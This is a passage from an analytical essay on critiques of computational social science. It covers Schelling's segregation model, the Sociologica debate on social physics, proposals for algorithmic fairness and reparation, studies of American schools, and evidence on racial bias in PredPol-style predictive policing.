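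The mechanism matters even to someone who cares mostly about banks and laws. Suppose a modeller adds a lender that refuses to lend to zeros on the left half of the board, and makes everyone indifferent to their neighbours. Only stars will fill the left half, so the map will look segregated despite their indifference. If the lender then drops its policy, ordinary moves will gradually mix the two groups. But if everyone wants half of their neighbours to be like them, ending the policy will not integrate the board. The zeros will stay where they are, because the first to move left would have only stars for neighbours.

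For this reason, Törnberg and Uitermark are wrong to say that such a model "negates the possibility of political action". Schelling points out that people who moved together could break a pattern that no one could break by moving alone, which is closer to an argument for political action than against it.

The critics have a better case about how people remember the model. Schelling's caveats take up a page of the article, but a student may learn only that mild preferences produce segregation, and conclude that nobody is responsible for it. A researcher could test this by teaching some students the model, others the history of mortgage lending, and a third group both, then asking each group what causes segregation and whether the government should act against it. Without such a test, the claim that the model hides institutions is a reasonable worry about teaching but a weak objection to the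 model itself.

### The debate in *Sociologica*

The journal *Sociologica* published a debate on these questions in August 2026. Marres (2026), the sociologist who organised it, asks in *Social Physics, or the Interpretative Turn?* whether social science should copy the natural sciences and look for fundamental patterns, or interpret what people mean by what they do. Marres describes Alex Pentland and Duncan Watts as leading figures in the revival of social physics, and quotes Watts's remark that digital communication had given social science its telescope. None of the contributors defends social physics, and Marres calls their set of views "inevitably partial".

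Törnberg and Uitermark argue that researchers use the word "complex" in two ways. Physicists mean *systems complexity*, in which simple parts interact to produce a whole that nobody could predict from the parts alone. A flock of birds is the usual example. Anthropologists mean that something is hard to grasp because its meanings are many, ambiguous and unstable, which they call *anthropological complexity*. On a segregated street, a physicist might look for a rule about moving house that reproduces the pattern, while an anthropologist would ask residents what they mean by "people like us" and might get a different answer from each.

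Törnberg and Uitermark think social physics fails because people, unlike flocking birds, have *reflexivity*, the capacity to learn what others say about them and change their behaviour. For example, people who read forecasts of house prices may buy or sell because of them. Törnberg and Uitermark conclude that there can be no social laws in the strong sense. They add that physics has taken people to the moon and social physics has achieved nothing comparable, although they grant that models from physics and epidemiology have helped researchers study polarisation and the spread of behaviour.

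This is a good argument against eternal laws, but a weaker one against patterns that people know about and cannot escape. All 70 people in Schelling's line could read the article and still end up in blocks, because none of them can rearrange the line alone. Knowing about a pattern changes it only if people can also act together.

Newer simulations might bring meaning into the models. In a traditional simulation, the researcher writes the rules that each agent follows. Some researchers now use a language model, an AI system trained on huge amounts of text, to play each agent. These agents can discuss their neighbours, argue about what is fair and persuade one another to stay. Törnberg and Uitermark think this could finally force social physicists to deal with interpretation.

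They also see new problems with using language models as agents. In Schelling's line model, anyone can explain why a star moved, for example because it had only three like neighbours. When a language model determines an agent's move, the reason is hard to trace because the output depends on billions of parameters. It is also hard to check whether the simulation works as real societies do. The model's training data probably includes descriptions of Schelling's work, so if the agents segregate, the researcher cannot easily tell whether the simulated situation caused this or the model reproduced a result from its training data.

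Törnberg and Uitermark add that these simulations do not begin to address institutions and inherited inequality. That seems too strong, because a researcher could make one agent a lender that can refuse loans. It would be harder to show that the agent refuses them as a real bank would.

Pardo-Guerra (2026), in *Machine Demons*, thinks enthusiasts for machine learning confuse two old ambitions. In the early 19th century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a being that knew the position of every particle and the forces acting on it, and could therefore calculate the whole future. The philosopher Auguste Comte, who called his project social physics, instead looked for regular relations between social phenomena and gave up the search for their ultimate causes. The Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet then used the same name for his work on the steady yearly rates of crime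 and suicide. Comte thought these averages lacked a theory, and invented the word "sociology" to distinguish his project from Quetelet's.

Pardo-Guerra argues that machine learning mostly produces patterns like Quetelet's, which researchers then describe as if they were causes. The study of missed hearings made this mistake when it treated a link between changing address and missing court as a reason to supervise defendants. The same link would appear if the court's outdated address list caused the missed hearings.

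More data will not remove the difficulty, according to Pardo-Guerra, who gives three reasons:

- Social categories change as people use them. Race means different things in Brazil and in Texas, and a model can use only the categories in its data.
- Many models learn from examples that someone has labelled. If a company trains software to recognise "professional fit", somebody first had to decide which candidates fitted, and the software then treats those decisions as the correct answers.
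- A pattern becomes knowledge only when a community of researchers judges what it means.

Pardo-Guerra still regards machine learning as a valuable tool. It would be a real break with the past if it led to new concepts, research communities able to test them, and theories that explain the patterns. Pardo-Guerra thinks none of this has happened yet.

Companies can gain from computational methods even if these predict social life poorly, partly because a company rarely needs to predict how a life will turn out. If it shows 100 million advertisements and raises the share that people click on from 2.0% to 2.1%, it gets 100,000 more clicks. It can find out what works by trying two designs, without a theory of society. Törnberg and Törnberg also say that platforms have more data and more sophisticated methods than academics do. Companies therefore probably depend less on the field's methods than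 the 2021 argument suggests, and more on its graduates and its reputation.

Other contributors are less interested in what the new methods can model. Friese, in *Interpretivism and AI*, rejects the claim that grounded theory, a way of building theory from close study of interviews and observations, was always meant to "measure" meaning. Friese accepts that measurement can help interpretation but thinks the two have different goals. Nick Gane and Roger Burrows come closest to the 2021 argument. Marres reports their view that the push to use AI in research is mainly about political economy, including savings for universities and the power of AI companies, and that people who treat it as a question of method misunderstand it.

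### Watts, Pentland and the case for solving problems

Watts fits the label of social physicist less well than the remark about the telescope suggests. In 2017, he complained that social science had too many theories of the same thing, and that the physicists who joined the field had only added to the confusion. Two famous models of how fads and riots spread, one from a sociologist and one from three economists, make incompatible assumptions. Researchers had cited each model thousands of times, but in more than 20 years hardly anyone had noticed the contradiction.

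As a remedy, Watts proposed that some social scientists start from a practical problem and ask which theories help to solve it. A team that has promised to raise turnout in a local election cannot leave a contradiction between two theories unresolved, because it has to choose what to do. Watts, a sociologist who was then a researcher at Microsoft, also discussed the proposal and how businesses could help in a Kellogg Insight interview, *How can social science become more solutions oriented*.

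This approach can work against powerful institutions as well as for them. One of Watts's examples is the "broken windows" theory, which holds that visible disorder leads to serious crime. American police departments adopted it although nobody had properly tested it, at a time when crime was falling for many reasons. If researchers had insisted on evidence that the solution worked, they might have spared some neighbourhoods years of aggressive policing.

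The difficulty with Watts's proposal is that it doesn't settle who defines the problem. Watts's three sample questions are about making advertising more effective, making an organisation more productive and encouraging helpful behaviour in a community. A manager might ask the first two. In the study of missed hearings, a court might ask which defendants to supervise, while the defendants would ask why the court never sits in the evening. A team could solve the court's problem without learning anything about the defendants' problem. Watts's proposal allows a team to start with the defendants' question, but defendants are less likely than managers or courts to have a research budget.

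Pentland is closer to what the critics have in mind. According to Törnberg and Uitermark, he wants to use large datasets to engineer better social systems, and points to social media as proof that social pressure can direct what people do. They object that this turns political disagreements into technical ones. For instance, an employer might find that staff produce more when colleagues press one another to stay late, but people would disagree about whether this makes the office better.

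A defender could reply that governments already steer people with taxes and speed limits, and may as well do it on good evidence. That is reasonable when voters have chosen the goal and can reject it later, but a platform's users can seldom do either. Törnberg and Uitermark also describe Pentland's political position as "unambiguous", which omits that he co-wrote, with Lazer, the 2020 article that called for laws to require ethical access to companies' data and rigorous audits of their platforms.

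### Society as a computer

*Computational foundations of the human world* (Hamilton, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) gives a different reason for comparing society to a physical or technical system. It proposes studying societies as if they were computers, because a market or a government has to combine information that many people hold separately, and computer scientists have ways to measure how hard such a task is.

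For example, if buyers care about combinations of goods, a market may need a price for every combination. Ten goods have 1,023 combinations, and thirty have more than a billion. If buyers value each good separately, ten prices are enough for ten goods. So whether prices can coordinate an economy depends partly on what people want, no matter who runs the market.

Hamilton and colleagues say their aim is descriptive. They call algorithmic fairness, transparency and data ethics critical issues, but say these concern how societies use digital algorithms, which is not their subject. They also distinguish their project from computational social science, because they want to understand how societies themselves compute rather than apply computers to social data. Much of the 2021 argument therefore does not apply to their paper, which often discusses hunter-gatherers, who produced no platform data.

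A study that aims only to describe society can still be one-sided. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that larger societies reorganised into layers of officials partly because this helped them to process information. Officials can also collect taxes and impose forced labour for a ruler. A model that counted only information processing would make hierarchy look like a solution that everyone needed. Historians could check whether new layers of officials appeared when coordination became harder or when one group conquered another. If conquest explained more, the model would be wrong about history, and that criticism would apply even if fairness were set aside.

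### Useful, false or skewed

A finding's usefulness to a company is poor evidence of whether it is true. A company needs accurate results to predict clicks, but it may benefit from exaggerated ones when it wants to impress advertisers. The RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US military, sponsored Schelling's study, but that has no bearing on whether the stars and zeros in his model separate. Schelling points out that any reader can check the result with a roll of pennies and a roll of nickels.

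The 2021 argument combines several claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The findings are false | A pattern disappears when a platform changes a feature, or in data from elsewhere | The pattern holds on platforms with different designs and in surveys |
| The agenda is skewed | Researchers ask fewer questions that could cost companies money once they have company jobs, funds or data | Their questions stay the same |
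| Companies rely on the field's methods | Product teams adopt methods that academics developed | They develop their own, or use methods that academics took from industry |
| The field lends companies legitimacy | Investors or regulators trust a company more because of academic work | They ignore the research, or use it against the company |

On the first claim, a failed test would usually narrow the scope of a finding without overturning it. If messages stopped spreading in cascades after Twitter removed the retweet button, the finding that they had spread that way before would still be true. The researcher's mistake would be calling the pattern a law of human behaviour. The critics have good reason to expect such mistakes, and other scientists can correct them with ordinary methods.

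A skewed agenda is harder to detect. Suppose 10% of papers by researchers with company ties deal with harm to users, compared with 30% of papers by everyone else. People who want to study harm may avoid working with companies, so this gap would not show that companies had changed anyone's mind. Following the same researchers before and after they take a company job would provide better evidence, and comparing them with similar researchers who turned one down would be better still. Törnberg and Uitermark show that leading scholars are close to companies, which plausibly affects what those scholars study, but they do not measure this effect.

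The standard checks on individual studies will not reveal a skewed research agenda. A field could publish a hundred accurate studies of how to keep people scrolling and none of how to help them stop. Each study might protect privacy, obtain consent and treat all groups equally well, so the omission would be visible only to someone who looked at all the studies together.

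## Proposals to keep computational methods and widen the questions

Many people who accept some of this criticism still want to use the field's methods. Some would only add questions to the ethics process, while others would replace fairness with reparation as the goal. Universities and journals could more easily enforce the added questions, but researchers could also more easily answer them without changing their studies.

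### A wider research ethics

Leslie sorts the ethical problems of computational social science into five classes:

- *Treatment of research subjects.* Even anonymous records can identify people once someone links them to another dataset.
- *Impacts on people and communities.* A company or government may use a finding to manipulate people who never took part in the study.
- *Quality.* Fake accounts can distort the data, and a model may be too complex for anyone to explain.
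- *Integrity.* The companies and public agencies that researchers depend on may set the research agenda.
- *Equity.* Samples leave out people who are seldom online, and researchers in rich countries may profit from data that colleagues in poorer countries worked to collect.

Privacy and consent rules cover how researchers treat their subjects, and bias checks catch some problems of quality and equity. The standard checks barely address integrity or a study's effects on people outside it.

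Leslie wants researchers to consider a study's context, anticipate its impacts, reflect on its purposes and their own position and power, involve the people it affects, and document what they do. When reflecting on their power, they would ask who else influences their agenda and how much they rely on those people's data and computers. They would also ask whether the study reinforces or challenges the imbalance of power between them and the people it affects.

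The team studying missed hearings would first record that the court supplied the data and will receive the recommendations. It would then list the people the study could affect and decide how far to involve them. It could inform them of its decisions, consult them on questions it had already chosen, share decisions with them as partners, or let them set the agenda, for instance through a citizens' jury. Even consulting a few defendants would probably have revealed the misaddressed notices. Leslie matches the level of involvement to the study's risks, but allows a team that lacks time or money to involve people less if it documents its reasons.

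Leslie also wants teams to consider effects that build up across many projects. A hundred studies of how to nudge people could together help companies manipulate whole populations, even though one alone may be harmless. Considering these effects partly addresses the problem of a skewed research agenda, although a single team can do little about other teams' studies.

Funders, journals and conferences could require all of this, but they can check much more easily that a team wrote a statement about power than that writing it changed anything. In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, began requiring authors to discuss the wider consequences of their work. Technical researchers protested that they lacked the training, and the next year the conference turned the requirement into a checklist. Leslie wants better training and standard procedures, and warns against treating ethics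 as a one-off box-ticking exercise. Still, no answer to the questions about power would automatically stop a study.

A newer service avoids this problem by giving up enforcement. Arora and Durán (2026) describe a reflection tool from TU Delft, a Dutch university, in the ODISSEI post *Navigating Ethics in Computational Social Science*. A researcher spends about 30 minutes on an online form and then has a confidential conversation with a reviewer, who acts as a sounding board but leaves the final decisions to the researcher.

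Arora and Durán give examples of issues that might arise. One model failed to predict a student's low grades because it relied on a survey answer that she was "not very close" to her mother, which hid a history of severe abuse. In another example, researchers use mobile phone data to map informal work among migrants. Aid groups could use the map to find people who need help, but a government could use it for surveillance.

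A reviewer can follow up a vague answer in conversation, and a researcher can admit doubts without risking the project's approval. The service could therefore lead a willing team to ask why people miss hearings. But teams can ignore the advice, and those most likely to do so are probably the least likely to volunteer.

### Starting from a complaint

Wider ethics reviews would leave the fairness measures as they are, but in 2020 Fazelpour and Lipton proposed a different way of thinking about fairness. Their paper, *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, uses political philosophy's distinction between ideal and non-ideal theory. In *ideal theory*, a philosopher describes a perfectly just society and judges the real one by how far it falls short. Fazelpour and Lipton think fairness researchers do this on a small scale. The researchers choose an ideal, such as that race should make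 no difference to a decision, then write a formula for the distance from it and adjust the algorithm to reduce that distance.

Moving closer to an ideal can make things worse. Officials in a perfectly just society might have no reason to notice race, but if officials stopped noticing it now, they would have to end programmes that address past discrimination. An ideal can also leave out some wrongs. A judge who denied parole to everyone, whatever the facts of their cases, would treat all groups equally but still violate each prisoner's right to due process.

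*Non-ideal theory* starts from an actual complaint. Fazelpour and Lipton, following the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, want people to find out what causes the problem, what would help, and who has a responsibility to act. An ideal is only a hypothesis about what might help, and people should revise it if it doesn't.

The team studying missed hearings would therefore phone some defendants before fitting a model. If several said their notices went to old addresses, the team would find out who maintains the court's address list and test whether correcting it improved attendance. Journals could enforce part of this approach by asking for evidence about causes whenever a paper recommends an intervention.

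This answers the structural objection well when the cause lies inside one institution. It is harder to apply to a case like Sandy's, in which no single landlord or employer could have solved the problem.

### Changing what happens before and after a decision

In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2022) looks for remedies in the conditions that precede a decision and the consequences that follow it. A risk tool that predicted reoffending perfectly would avoid the conflict between fairness measures, but it would still flag a larger share of Black defendants if a larger share of them reoffended. A court that jailed everyone it flagged would be punishing Black communities for conditions that discrimination helped to create.

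Green calls the usual approach *formal* algorithmic fairness, because it considers only whether a decision treats like cases alike. The alternative, *substantive* algorithmic fairness, aims to reduce social hierarchies. The *relational response* does this by reducing differences between groups before anyone makes a decision, and the *structural response* does it by making less depend on the decision. In college admissions, the relational response would include sharing school resources more equally, and the structural response would create more ways to live comfortably without a degree.

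In the earlier example, the false positive rates were 20% in group A and 5% in group B. If social reforms cut group A's base rate from 50% to 35%, and the tool's positive predictive value and sensitivity stayed the same, group A's false positive rate would fall to about 11%. If the court also sent flagged people a reminder and a bus ticket instead of detaining them, a wrong flag would do them very little harm.

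The conflict between fairness measures matters less when groups are more alike or the consequences are milder. Green's "escape" does not refute the mathematics behind that conflict, and Green does not say it does.

A research team can change what it compares, even though it cannot reform the schools, and better schools would not help a defendant whose hearing is next week. The team could test two risk tools against releasing everyone and sending reminders of court dates, instead of testing the tools against each other. A journal's referees could insist on this comparison, which might show that the court needs neither tool. The comparison would address the structural objection in a way that equal error rates could not, although only a court or legislature could act on the result.

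### Measuring places as well as people

Fairness researchers usually compare people by *sensitive attributes*, such as race and sex. In *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, Tang, London and colleagues (2025), including Kasirzadeh, propose that researchers also measure *social determinants*, which are conditions that people share because they live in the same place or depend on the same institution.

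In their definition, a social determinant must describe a context rather than an individual, and it must vary largely because of social forces such as policy or investment. If researchers calculate it by combining data about individuals, they must also group those individuals using boundaries that were not drawn according to the characteristic being measured.

| Variable | Classification | Reason |
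|---|---|---|
| An applicant's race | Sensitive attribute | It describes a person |
| A zip code | Not a social determinant | It is only an administrative label |
| School funding per pupil in a zip code | Social determinant | It describes a condition that policy shapes |
| Racial make-up of a zip code | Social determinant | Postal routes set the boundary |
| Racial make-up of a district on a redlining map | Proxy for a sensitive attribute | Officials drew the boundary by race |

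The last row looks odd because redlining is a textbook case of structural injustice, but the definition seems to allow other facts about the same districts, such as whether banks refused loans there. Social determinants are useful mainly because people can change them. Unlike the zip code itself, the school funding and air quality within it are things a state can improve.

The best evidence in the paper comes from about 54,000 records of breast cancer screening at OSF HealthCare, an American hospital system. On average, white women in the most deprived areas had their first screening more than three years later than those in the least deprived areas, although the hospital system used the same screening guideline everywhere. A check by race and sex would have missed this gap because both groups were white women.

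Tang and colleagues then simulated 10,000 screenings in a poor region. When they replaced women's ages at first screening with those from a rich region, early detections rose from 1,367 to 1,461, or about 7%. They say this is not a causal estimate. The simulation also assumes that the whole age gap would close, without testing any policy that might close it.

They also looked at census data from California, where the median income of African American women was $38,000 in the least deprived areas and $18,800 in the most deprived. This is weaker evidence that places affect people, because the index they used already ranks areas by socio-economic disadvantage, and people who earn more can move to less deprived areas.

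Tang and colleagues also prove a result about racial quotas in college admissions. In their model, applicants' preparation depends on whether they come from a rich or a poor region, not on race. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants belong to an under-represented minority, and the college has 100 places. A quota gives the minority 30 places instead of the 20 that would match its share of applicants, so the college admits 15% of minority applicants and 8.75% of the others.

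If the two regions have equally good schools, a majority applicant from the poor region needs a higher score than a minority applicant from the rich region, because the first must be in the top 8.75% and the second only in the top 15%. If the rich region's schools are much better, its top 15% may outscore the poor region's top 8.75%, which removes this unfairness. By their formula, the majority applicant is sure to need the higher score unless, at some score, applicants from the rich region are at least 15/8.75, or about 1.7, times as likely to qualify. So a quota is more likely to create this unfairness as the regions become more equal.

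As the regions become more equal, applicants from the poor region also lose less by growing up there, which makes the paradox less troubling. The paradox also seems to depend on the college taking the same share of each group from both regions. If the college instead used a single cutoff for each racial group, majority applicants would face the higher cutoff no matter how unequal the regions were.

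A researcher could start on this proposal now by linking an existing dataset to an index of neighbourhood deprivation. Data archives could supply deprivation measures while keeping exact addresses in restricted storage. Journals could then require *social determinant parity*, a measure suggested by Tang and colleagues that compares outcomes across levels of deprivation, much as older measures do across races.

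This proposal could become a formality more easily than the others. A hospital could adjust its predictions until they were equal across neighbourhoods while the women in poor areas still had no way to get to a clinic. Tang and colleagues try to prevent this by asking researchers to measure injustice before correcting for it, and to identify conditions that someone could change. A hospital that used the measure to decide where to send a mobile clinic would address the structural objection.

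### Changing the purpose of research

Törnberg and Uitermark want to keep the field's methods but use them for different ends. They base their heterodox computational social science on *critical realism*, a philosophy which holds that society has real structures and causes, but that people know them only through partial descriptions. They give the programme four features:

- It is *critical*. Researchers decide whom their work should help, and look for ways in which society could be different.
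- It is *methodologically pluralist*. They combine computation with interviews and fieldwork to see different sides of a subject, and not merely to confirm a result.
- It is *interpretative*. They study what people mean by their actions, because people's reasons are among the causes of what they do.
- It is *explanative*. They trace causes from individuals up to institutions and from institutions back down to individuals.

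Their example is the way people follow one another on Twitter. A conventional study might find that a few accounts have most of the followers and look for a universal law behind the pattern. Researchers in the neighbouring field of digital methods would study how the follow button shapes the platform's culture. A heterodox researcher would begin with the same unequal distribution, then ask which design features produced it, what effects it has, and whose interests it serves.

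Such a researcher could keep the network data and the code, but also interview users and trace how the company changed its design. This answers the structural objection more directly than a new fairness measure would, because the researcher also studies the company. Funders could pay for teams that include both programmers and interviewers.

Nobody could enforce the commitment to take sides, and a journal that tried would give Aksoy and colleagues good reason to complain about political tests. There is also a scientific risk that a researcher who expects a design to serve the company will stop looking after finding that it does, without checking whether users like it too. Comparing what users did before and after a design change would help guard against this.

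Davis and Williams (2026), in *The Injustice of Fairness*, propose replacing fairness as the goal with *algorithmic reparation*, the use of algorithms to help repair past and present injustice. The idea goes back to *Algorithmic Reparation* (2021), an article they wrote with a third sociologist, Yang. It reviewed techniques such as equalising error rates and calibrating scores, and blamed their failures on "algorithmic idealism".

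In home lending, for example, a bank that wanted to be fair in the usual sense would give equally creditworthy applicants the same chance of a loan. A bank trying to make reparation might instead give priority to families whom redlining had shut out, even if some were riskier borrowers. Researchers would have to work out who lost what, who was responsible, and what would make up for the loss. Computational methods could help, for instance by matching old maps to property records.

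This proposal answers the structural objection most fully, because it aims to correct past injustice. It would also need the most political support, and a reparations programme is within the power of a legislature but not an ethics board. Green points out that proposals of this kind give up the requirement that a score mean the same thing for every group, and that American antidiscrimination law would generally forbid this. The bank could give priority by former address instead of race, but a court might decide that address was a proxy for race.

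Davis and Williams also describe efforts towards fairness as unsuccessful so far. This is too sweeping, because Facebook, for example, changed how it delivered advertisements. People can support reparation without believing that every smaller correction failed.

### Two studies of American schools

In *Computational Social Science and Critical Studies of Education and Technology* (2025), the social scientists Rebecca Eynon and Nabeel Gillani give a more practical picture of critical computational work. They reflect on a study they wrote with colleagues and on another project that was still under way.

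The finished study was about websites where American parents review schools. The team collected more than 800,000 reviews of over 110,000 schools from one such website, with its permission. It linked the reviews to census data on each neighbourhood, the schools' average test scores, and how much pupils' scores improved each year. It then adapted BERT, a language model trained on books and Wikipedia, to find which words were associated with which kinds of school.

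Urban schools and schools with richer families were more likely to have reviews. The language of the reviews was related to average test scores but not to improvement. Suppose pupils at one school arrive two years ahead and make average progress, while pupils at another arrive two years behind and catch up quickly. A parent who relied on reviews might choose the first school even though the second does more for its pupils. The team did not observe which schools parents chose, so this effect is plausible but unproven.

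Reviewers also wrote about different things at different schools. The phrase "the pta", for the parent–teacher association, was less common at schools where more pupils received free or cheaper lunches. Parents at richer, whiter schools with higher scores were more likely to mention "special needs". The team could not tell from this whether poorer children get too little special education or whether schools use it to separate them from others, and wished it had more interviews or similar evidence.

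Eynon and Gillani think the study followed several principles that supporters of algorithmic fairness would largely endorse. The reviews were public, and the team documented its choices and was careful about its claims. Yet Eynon and Gillani say the study illustrates "the limits of algorithmic fairness" as a way of judging such research. The team took for granted school choice, which many critics see as part of turning education into a market. It also defined a good school by improvement in test scores, partly because policymakers do.

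They call the study "somewhat unconvincing" as an attempt to reclaim computational methods for critical research. That may be a little harsh, because a researcher can accept a policy's goal and still find evidence that the policy fails to meet it. Supporters of school choice say that ratings websites help parents choose well and so reduce inequality, and the study gives them reason to doubt this.

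The second project is about the boundaries that decide which school a child attends. American school districts can redraw these boundaries to reduce segregation, but parents often object, and officials tend to hear most from privileged families. Drawing up each plan with existing software is also slow, so a district may consider only a few of the many possible maps.

Suppose two schools have 500 pupils each, with 400 from poor families at the first and 100 at the second. If 150 poor pupils from the first school swapped places with 150 better-off pupils from the second, half the pupils at each school would be from poor families. An algorithm could search for attendance boundaries that came close to that balance without making anyone's journey much longer.

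The researchers partnered with a large public school district and planned three phases of work. First, they would use algorithms to find the boundaries with the most potential for change. Next, they would work with community groups and district leaders to design a platform where families could say what they value, for instance through surveys, voice notes or comments on a map. Finally, they would feed the answers into the algorithm, show families how their views had changed the proposed maps, and repeat the process. They also went door to door and gave extra weight to groups that officials seldom hear from.

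Eynon and Gillani distinguish research that is critical "with a small c", which uses theory and questions its own assumptions, from research with a capital C, which also tries to bring about social change. They think both projects are critical in the first sense, but only the boundary project is critical in the second. They advise researchers to consider six areas: criticality, philosophy, inclusivity, context, classification and responsibility. A university could easily turn this list into a form, but would find it much harder to do the same with a lasting partnership with a school district. Even with such a partnership, the district could still reject the resulting plan.

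They also have doubts about the second project, because participation takes time and effort from people who may have little to spare. Both projects also reflect a Western view of education. More broadly, they worry that critical researchers who adopt computational methods may end up strengthening the companies and policies they oppose.

The project's early results also complicated its goal. Some families from marginalised groups worried that integration would mean their children lost the special programmes at their current schools, and some thought the district should share its resources more equally instead. If most families took that view, no new map would satisfy them, and taking them seriously would mean asking the district to change its budget.

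## What a passed bias check shows

Whether passing a bias check answers the main objection to a study, or to a tool built from it, depends on what people object to. Proof that a new school map treats every racial group alike, for example, would not satisfy families who want a bigger school budget. Predictive policing is a good test case because it began as academic modelling of crime and researchers have checked it for bias in several ways, with different results.

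### From earthquakes to patrol maps

Jeffrey Brantingham, an anthropologist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), helped to develop the best-known system, PredPol, with money from the National Science Foundation. It divides a city into boxes 500 feet square and marks those where it expects the most crime. The model comes from seismology. Aftershocks follow earthquakes, and burglars often return to the same street. The expected rate of crime in box $n$ at time $t$ is

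$$\lambda_n(t) = \mu_n + \sum_{t_i<t} \theta\omega e^{-\omega(t-t_i)}.$$

Here $\mu_n$ is the box's background rate, and each crime recorded there at an earlier time $t_i$ adds risk that fades at rate $\omega$. Over time, one recorded crime adds $\theta$ expected crimes, so if $\theta$ is 0.3, ten recorded burglaries add three expected crimes. The formula does not include race, and PredPol's founders called the system race-neutral. But the forecast depends on where officers patrol and who calls them, because a crime that the police never record adds nothing.

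### The Oakland simulation

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) tested what the algorithm would do with records of drug crime in Oakland, California. To measure drug use without police data, they built an artificial population matching the city's demographics and estimated its drug use from a national health survey. Estimated use was fairly even across the city, but drug arrests in 2010 were about 200 times as common in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere.

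They then ran the algorithm for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal in the two groups. In another run, they assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the software sent them, and fed those extra crimes back into it. The model increasingly predicted that most crime would be in the places it had already chosen.

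PredPol's defenders objected that nobody used the software this way. The Appeal's *The Truth About Predictive Policing and Race* called such fears hypothetical, and the company said it used only crimes that victims report, such as burglary. Lum and Isaac replied, in The Appeal's *Setting the Record Straight on Predictive Policing and Race*, that they had chosen drug crime because they could compare it with the health survey. An independent measure of burglary is harder to find.

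Victims' reports can also bias an algorithm's predictions. In a simulation of Bogotá by Nil-Jana Akpinar and co-authors, models predicted fewer hot spots in districts where victims seldom report crime, whatever the true crime rate. That error would leave some neighbourhoods with too few patrols, the opposite of the problem in Oakland.

The Oakland baseline also has a weakness. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), Lum and Isaac accept that they assumed drug crime happens in proportion to where drug users live. People may buy or use drugs elsewhere, which could explain some of the gap in arrests, though probably not a 200-fold gap.

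### The Los Angeles trial

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reports a randomized experiment. Brantingham and Mohler were founders of PredPol. Between November 2011 and January 2013, patrol officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) received a daily map with 20 boxes to visit when they had time. The algorithm chose the boxes on some days and a police analyst chose them on others, in random order, and nobody told the officers which. The maps targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars. After dropping days on which no analyst was available, the researchers had 249 algorithm days and 261 analyst days.

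They found no significant difference in the racial mix of arrests. If the choice of map did not affect that mix, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one they observed about 70% of the time for all arrests in the divisions, and about 40% of the time for arrests inside the boxes. The shares below are calculated from their counts of Black, Latino and white arrests inside the boxes. The North Hollywood figures for algorithm days are scaled up because there were fewer of those days.

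| Division | Arrests, analyst days | Arrests, algorithm days | Black share, analyst days | Black share, algorithm days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 6% | 15% |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 26% | 26% |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 70% | 76% |

These are small numbers, and the paper has no calculation of *statistical power*, the chance that a study will detect a difference of a given size if there is one. A rough calculation for Southwest, treating each arrest as independent, gives a 95% confidence interval for the change in the Black share of

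$$0.064 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.696 \times 0.304}{102} + \frac{0.760 \times 0.240}{208}} = 0.064 \pm 0.106.$$

The data are therefore compatible with anything from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 17. The trial had an 80% chance of detecting a rise in that division only if the true rise was about 15 points.

The figures for whole divisions look much more precise. In Southwest, the Black share of all arrests was 66.4% on analyst days and 67.3% on algorithm days, and the same method gives a range for the change from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 3. But only 208 of the 2,702 arrests on algorithm days happened inside the boxes, so even a 10-point shift there would have moved the division's figure by less than one point. The trial therefore makes a large change across a division unlikely, but provides little evidence about a moderate change in the places where the software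 sent officers.

Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on algorithm days, while total arrests in each division stayed about the same or fell slightly. The algorithm seems to have moved arrests into the boxes more than it added to the total. Brantingham and colleagues point out that its boxes also had more recorded crime. Arrests per recorded crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in Foothill, at 8.5% against 14.9%. This is reassuring if the crime records are sound, which is part of what the critics dispute.

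### Compared with what?

The trial tested whether an algorithm produced a different racial mix of arrests from a human analyst using the department's existing methods. This was worth knowing because many people feared the software would make policing more discriminatory. But suppose 50 of every 100 arrests in Southwest would be of Black people under fair policing, and the analysts' maps led to 67; an algorithm that also led to 67 would pass.

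*Mathematicians Urge Colleagues to Boycott Police Work in Wake of Killings*, a 2020 *Nature* news story reprinted by Portside, reports critics' objection that the trial's control condition, ordinary policing, is itself racially skewed. Brantingham and colleagues had acknowledged that their analysis gave no guidance on whether arrests are "themselves systemically biased".

The design also made a feedback loop hard to detect. Algorithm days and analyst days alternated at random in the same divisions, so crimes recorded on either kind of day could influence later maps of both kinds. If patrols gradually distorted the records, the distortion would affect both sides of the comparison. The trial also did not count stops and searches that ended without an arrest. Arrests make up about 1.6% of the LAPD's contacts with the public. Brantingham and colleagues think it unlikely that other contacts rose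 while arrests did not, but they lacked the data to rule it out.

The simulation and the trial don't contradict each other, because Lum and Isaac compared patrols with estimated offending and Brantingham and colleagues compared an algorithm with analysts. Semsar, Waters and colleagues made both kinds of comparison for Baltimore in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026). They simulated 300 days of patrols using PredPol's algorithm and two versions of ordinary *hot-spot policing*, which sends officers to places with many recent crimes. They varied the number of officers, the types of crime and whether victims' reports counted, which gave eight scenarios.

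All the methods developed bias through feedback. PredPol's algorithm had the smallest average gap between Black and white neighbourhoods' shares of police in five scenarios, and it detected the most crime in seven. Semsar and colleagues warn that its bias tended to grow faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. But by one measure, the hot-spot method that used only the past month's crimes became biased fastest in five scenarios. In some scenarios, the extra police went to white neighbourhoods.

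These results depend on assumptions, including that each officer has a 50% chance of detecting any crime in the same neighbourhood. Still, they support both the critics' point that existing policing is a poor standard of fairness and the defenders' point that removing the software would not remove the bias.

### What happened to the systems

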